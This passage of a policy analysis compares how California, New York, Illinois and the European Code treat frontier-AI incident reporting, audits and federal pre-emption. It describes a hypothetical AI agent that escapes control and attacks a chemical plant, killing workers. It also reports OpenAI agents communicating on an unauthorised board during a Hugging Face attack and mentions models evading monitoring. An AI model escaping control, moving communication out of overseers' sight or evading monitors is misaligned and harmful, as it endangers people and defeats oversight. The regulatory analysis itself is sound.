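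### One incident, several authorities

Suppose this company has signed the European Code and sells a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in Europe and in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers learn that an agent running on the model has escaped their control, broken into the computers of a chemical plant near Antwerp and opened a valve. Two workers are dead, and gas is still leaking.

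Loss of control that causes a death is a critical safety incident in each state, and none of the three laws requires the death to occur there. The company's deadlines are:

- 9 a.m. on 2 March for warning an appropriate authority, such as the emergency services in Antwerp, because all three state laws allow only 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death;
- 9 a.m. on 4 March for reporting to New York's new office, and to the emergency agency and Attorney General in Illinois;
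- 6 March for reporting the cyberattack to the AI Office under the Code, or 3 March if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure;
- 16 March for reporting to California's Office of Emergency Services.

The states require much less information than the AI Office. The company must give them the date, why the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. It may amend the report later but does not have to. The AI Office receives a fuller first report and then regular updates. So although New York and Illinois may learn of the attack two days before the AI Office, they may know less about it a month later.

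If the plant's safety system closes the valve in time, so that nobody is hurt and repairs cost $30 million, the company must still report the cyberattack to the AI Office under the Code. It has to report to the states only if the agent also deceived its developer in the way the laws describe. The American rules therefore don't require reports of many of the near-disasters from which an authority could learn with the least harm.

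The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raises the same problem. It injured nobody, so SB 53 probably required a report only if OpenAI's agents had used deception to subvert the company's controls. The agents exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, but it is debatable whether that was deception. If it was, and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the company had until 4 August to report it. California keeps such reports confidential and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information in annual reports starting in 2027.

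### Publication and confidential filing

Anyone can read a Californian framework and compare it with a rival's, so outsiders can catch mistakes that a state office misses. The company may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must normally describe and justify the redactions. A European signatory, by contrast, initially decides for itself whether to publish even a summary.

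Publication also gives a company's promises legal force. An attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. This gives companies a reason to promise little. A company that stops outside testing after ten days has broken a promise of "20 days of outside testing", but it could defend itself much more easily if it had promised only "appropriate testing". The state can object if a framework omits a required topic, but the laws do not let it decide that a company's danger threshold is too high. In Europe, by contrast, the AI Office can challenge a signatory's threshold as inadequate.

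Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to start with structured transparency and build the evidence for later regulation. That argument is sensible where legislators do not yet know which safeguards work, but weaker where the most important evidence is inside the company. As the law firm Akerman points out, neither California nor New York has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework.

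Companies may report facts confidentially that they would never publish, such as an unreleased model's attempts to evade monitoring. California's legislators also defended secrecy by arguing that publishing incident reports could threaten public safety or hamper the response. But companies file only summaries of their internal-use assessments, and an emergency office may have nobody who can tell a good summary from a bad one. The AI Office has a safety team and can demand the full assessment, and a state without similar expertise and powers may be unable to judge even a frank report.

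### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois also requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. The auditor must have experience with technical experts in model safety and receives access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

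The law bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but not on condition of a favourable result. The auditor still has a reason to be lenient, because the developer chooses whom to hire next year. The law does not expressly stop a firm from auditing a developer that provides most of its income, whereas the European Code requires external evaluators to be free of financial dependence.

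The auditor checks whether the company substantially followed the law's requirements, including its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. A company with a careless danger threshold could pass if it applied that threshold consistently. Unlike a European external evaluator, the auditor does not have to test the model. But an evaluator who tests a model for a month may never learn that the company skipped an approval step or ignored a warning from its staff, so the two checks would complement each other.

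Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It sends the same redacted copy to the state. The Attorney General can also ask for access to the report, but the company may redact that version too. Illinois therefore gives a private auditor more information than it gives the officials who enforce the law.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes the audit as part of a move from self-reporting to verification. It groups parts of the European Act with the older, disclosure-based laws. This grouping is fair to the European documents, but the Commission's power to test a model is also a form of verification, and a stronger one if used.

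The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. Both companies apparently consider annual audits bearable, and a common rule would impose the cost on their large competitors too. Nobody can yet know how strict the auditors will be, since the first mandatory audits are more than a year away.

### California's laws on auditors

In September 2026, California's governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who carry out such checks. SB 813 creates a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems and models. These organisations need appropriate expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The framework takes effect on 1 January 2027 under the state's Government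 Operations Agency. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

The California governor's office called the state's standards for independent AI audits the nation's first, according to Ramos. That is generous, because Illinois had already set rules on auditors' competence and independence in July. Illinois also made audits compulsory, while California is trying to create a supply of credible auditors. A developer that needs an audit in Illinois could look for a firm on California's registry, although Illinois does not require this.

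### Federal attempts to override state laws

A valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which American lawyers call pre-emption. Technology companies want Congress to replace the states' rules with one national standard. Their trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions. Despite the number of bills, the three laws in this comparison are similar enough that a large developer could write one framework for all of them, though it would have to follow different reporting deadlines.

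Congress has so far refused to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a statement that its rules implicitly override certain state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's argument that neither the president nor the agency has the authority to override state laws.

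Political pressure can block state legislation without a federal statute. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill similar to California's law. The bill had cleared a Utah House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

In June 2026, a draft in the House of Representatives proposed freezing state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July. The act would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York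 and Illinois laws.

The Democrats' victory in the November elections changed the prospects for the bill. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would set a federal minimum and leave more protective state laws in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. If the federal law required incident reports within 72 hours but no audits, it would presumably override California's 15-day deadline and leave the Illinois audit requirement in place. Other cases would be harder to resolve, such as a federal law that required more detailed reports than New York's but allowed more time for them.

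At a debate in Washington on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, still argued for a standard that companies could follow in all 50 states. Utah's Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the failed bill, was willing to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but opposed a three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The new Congress meets in January, days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect.
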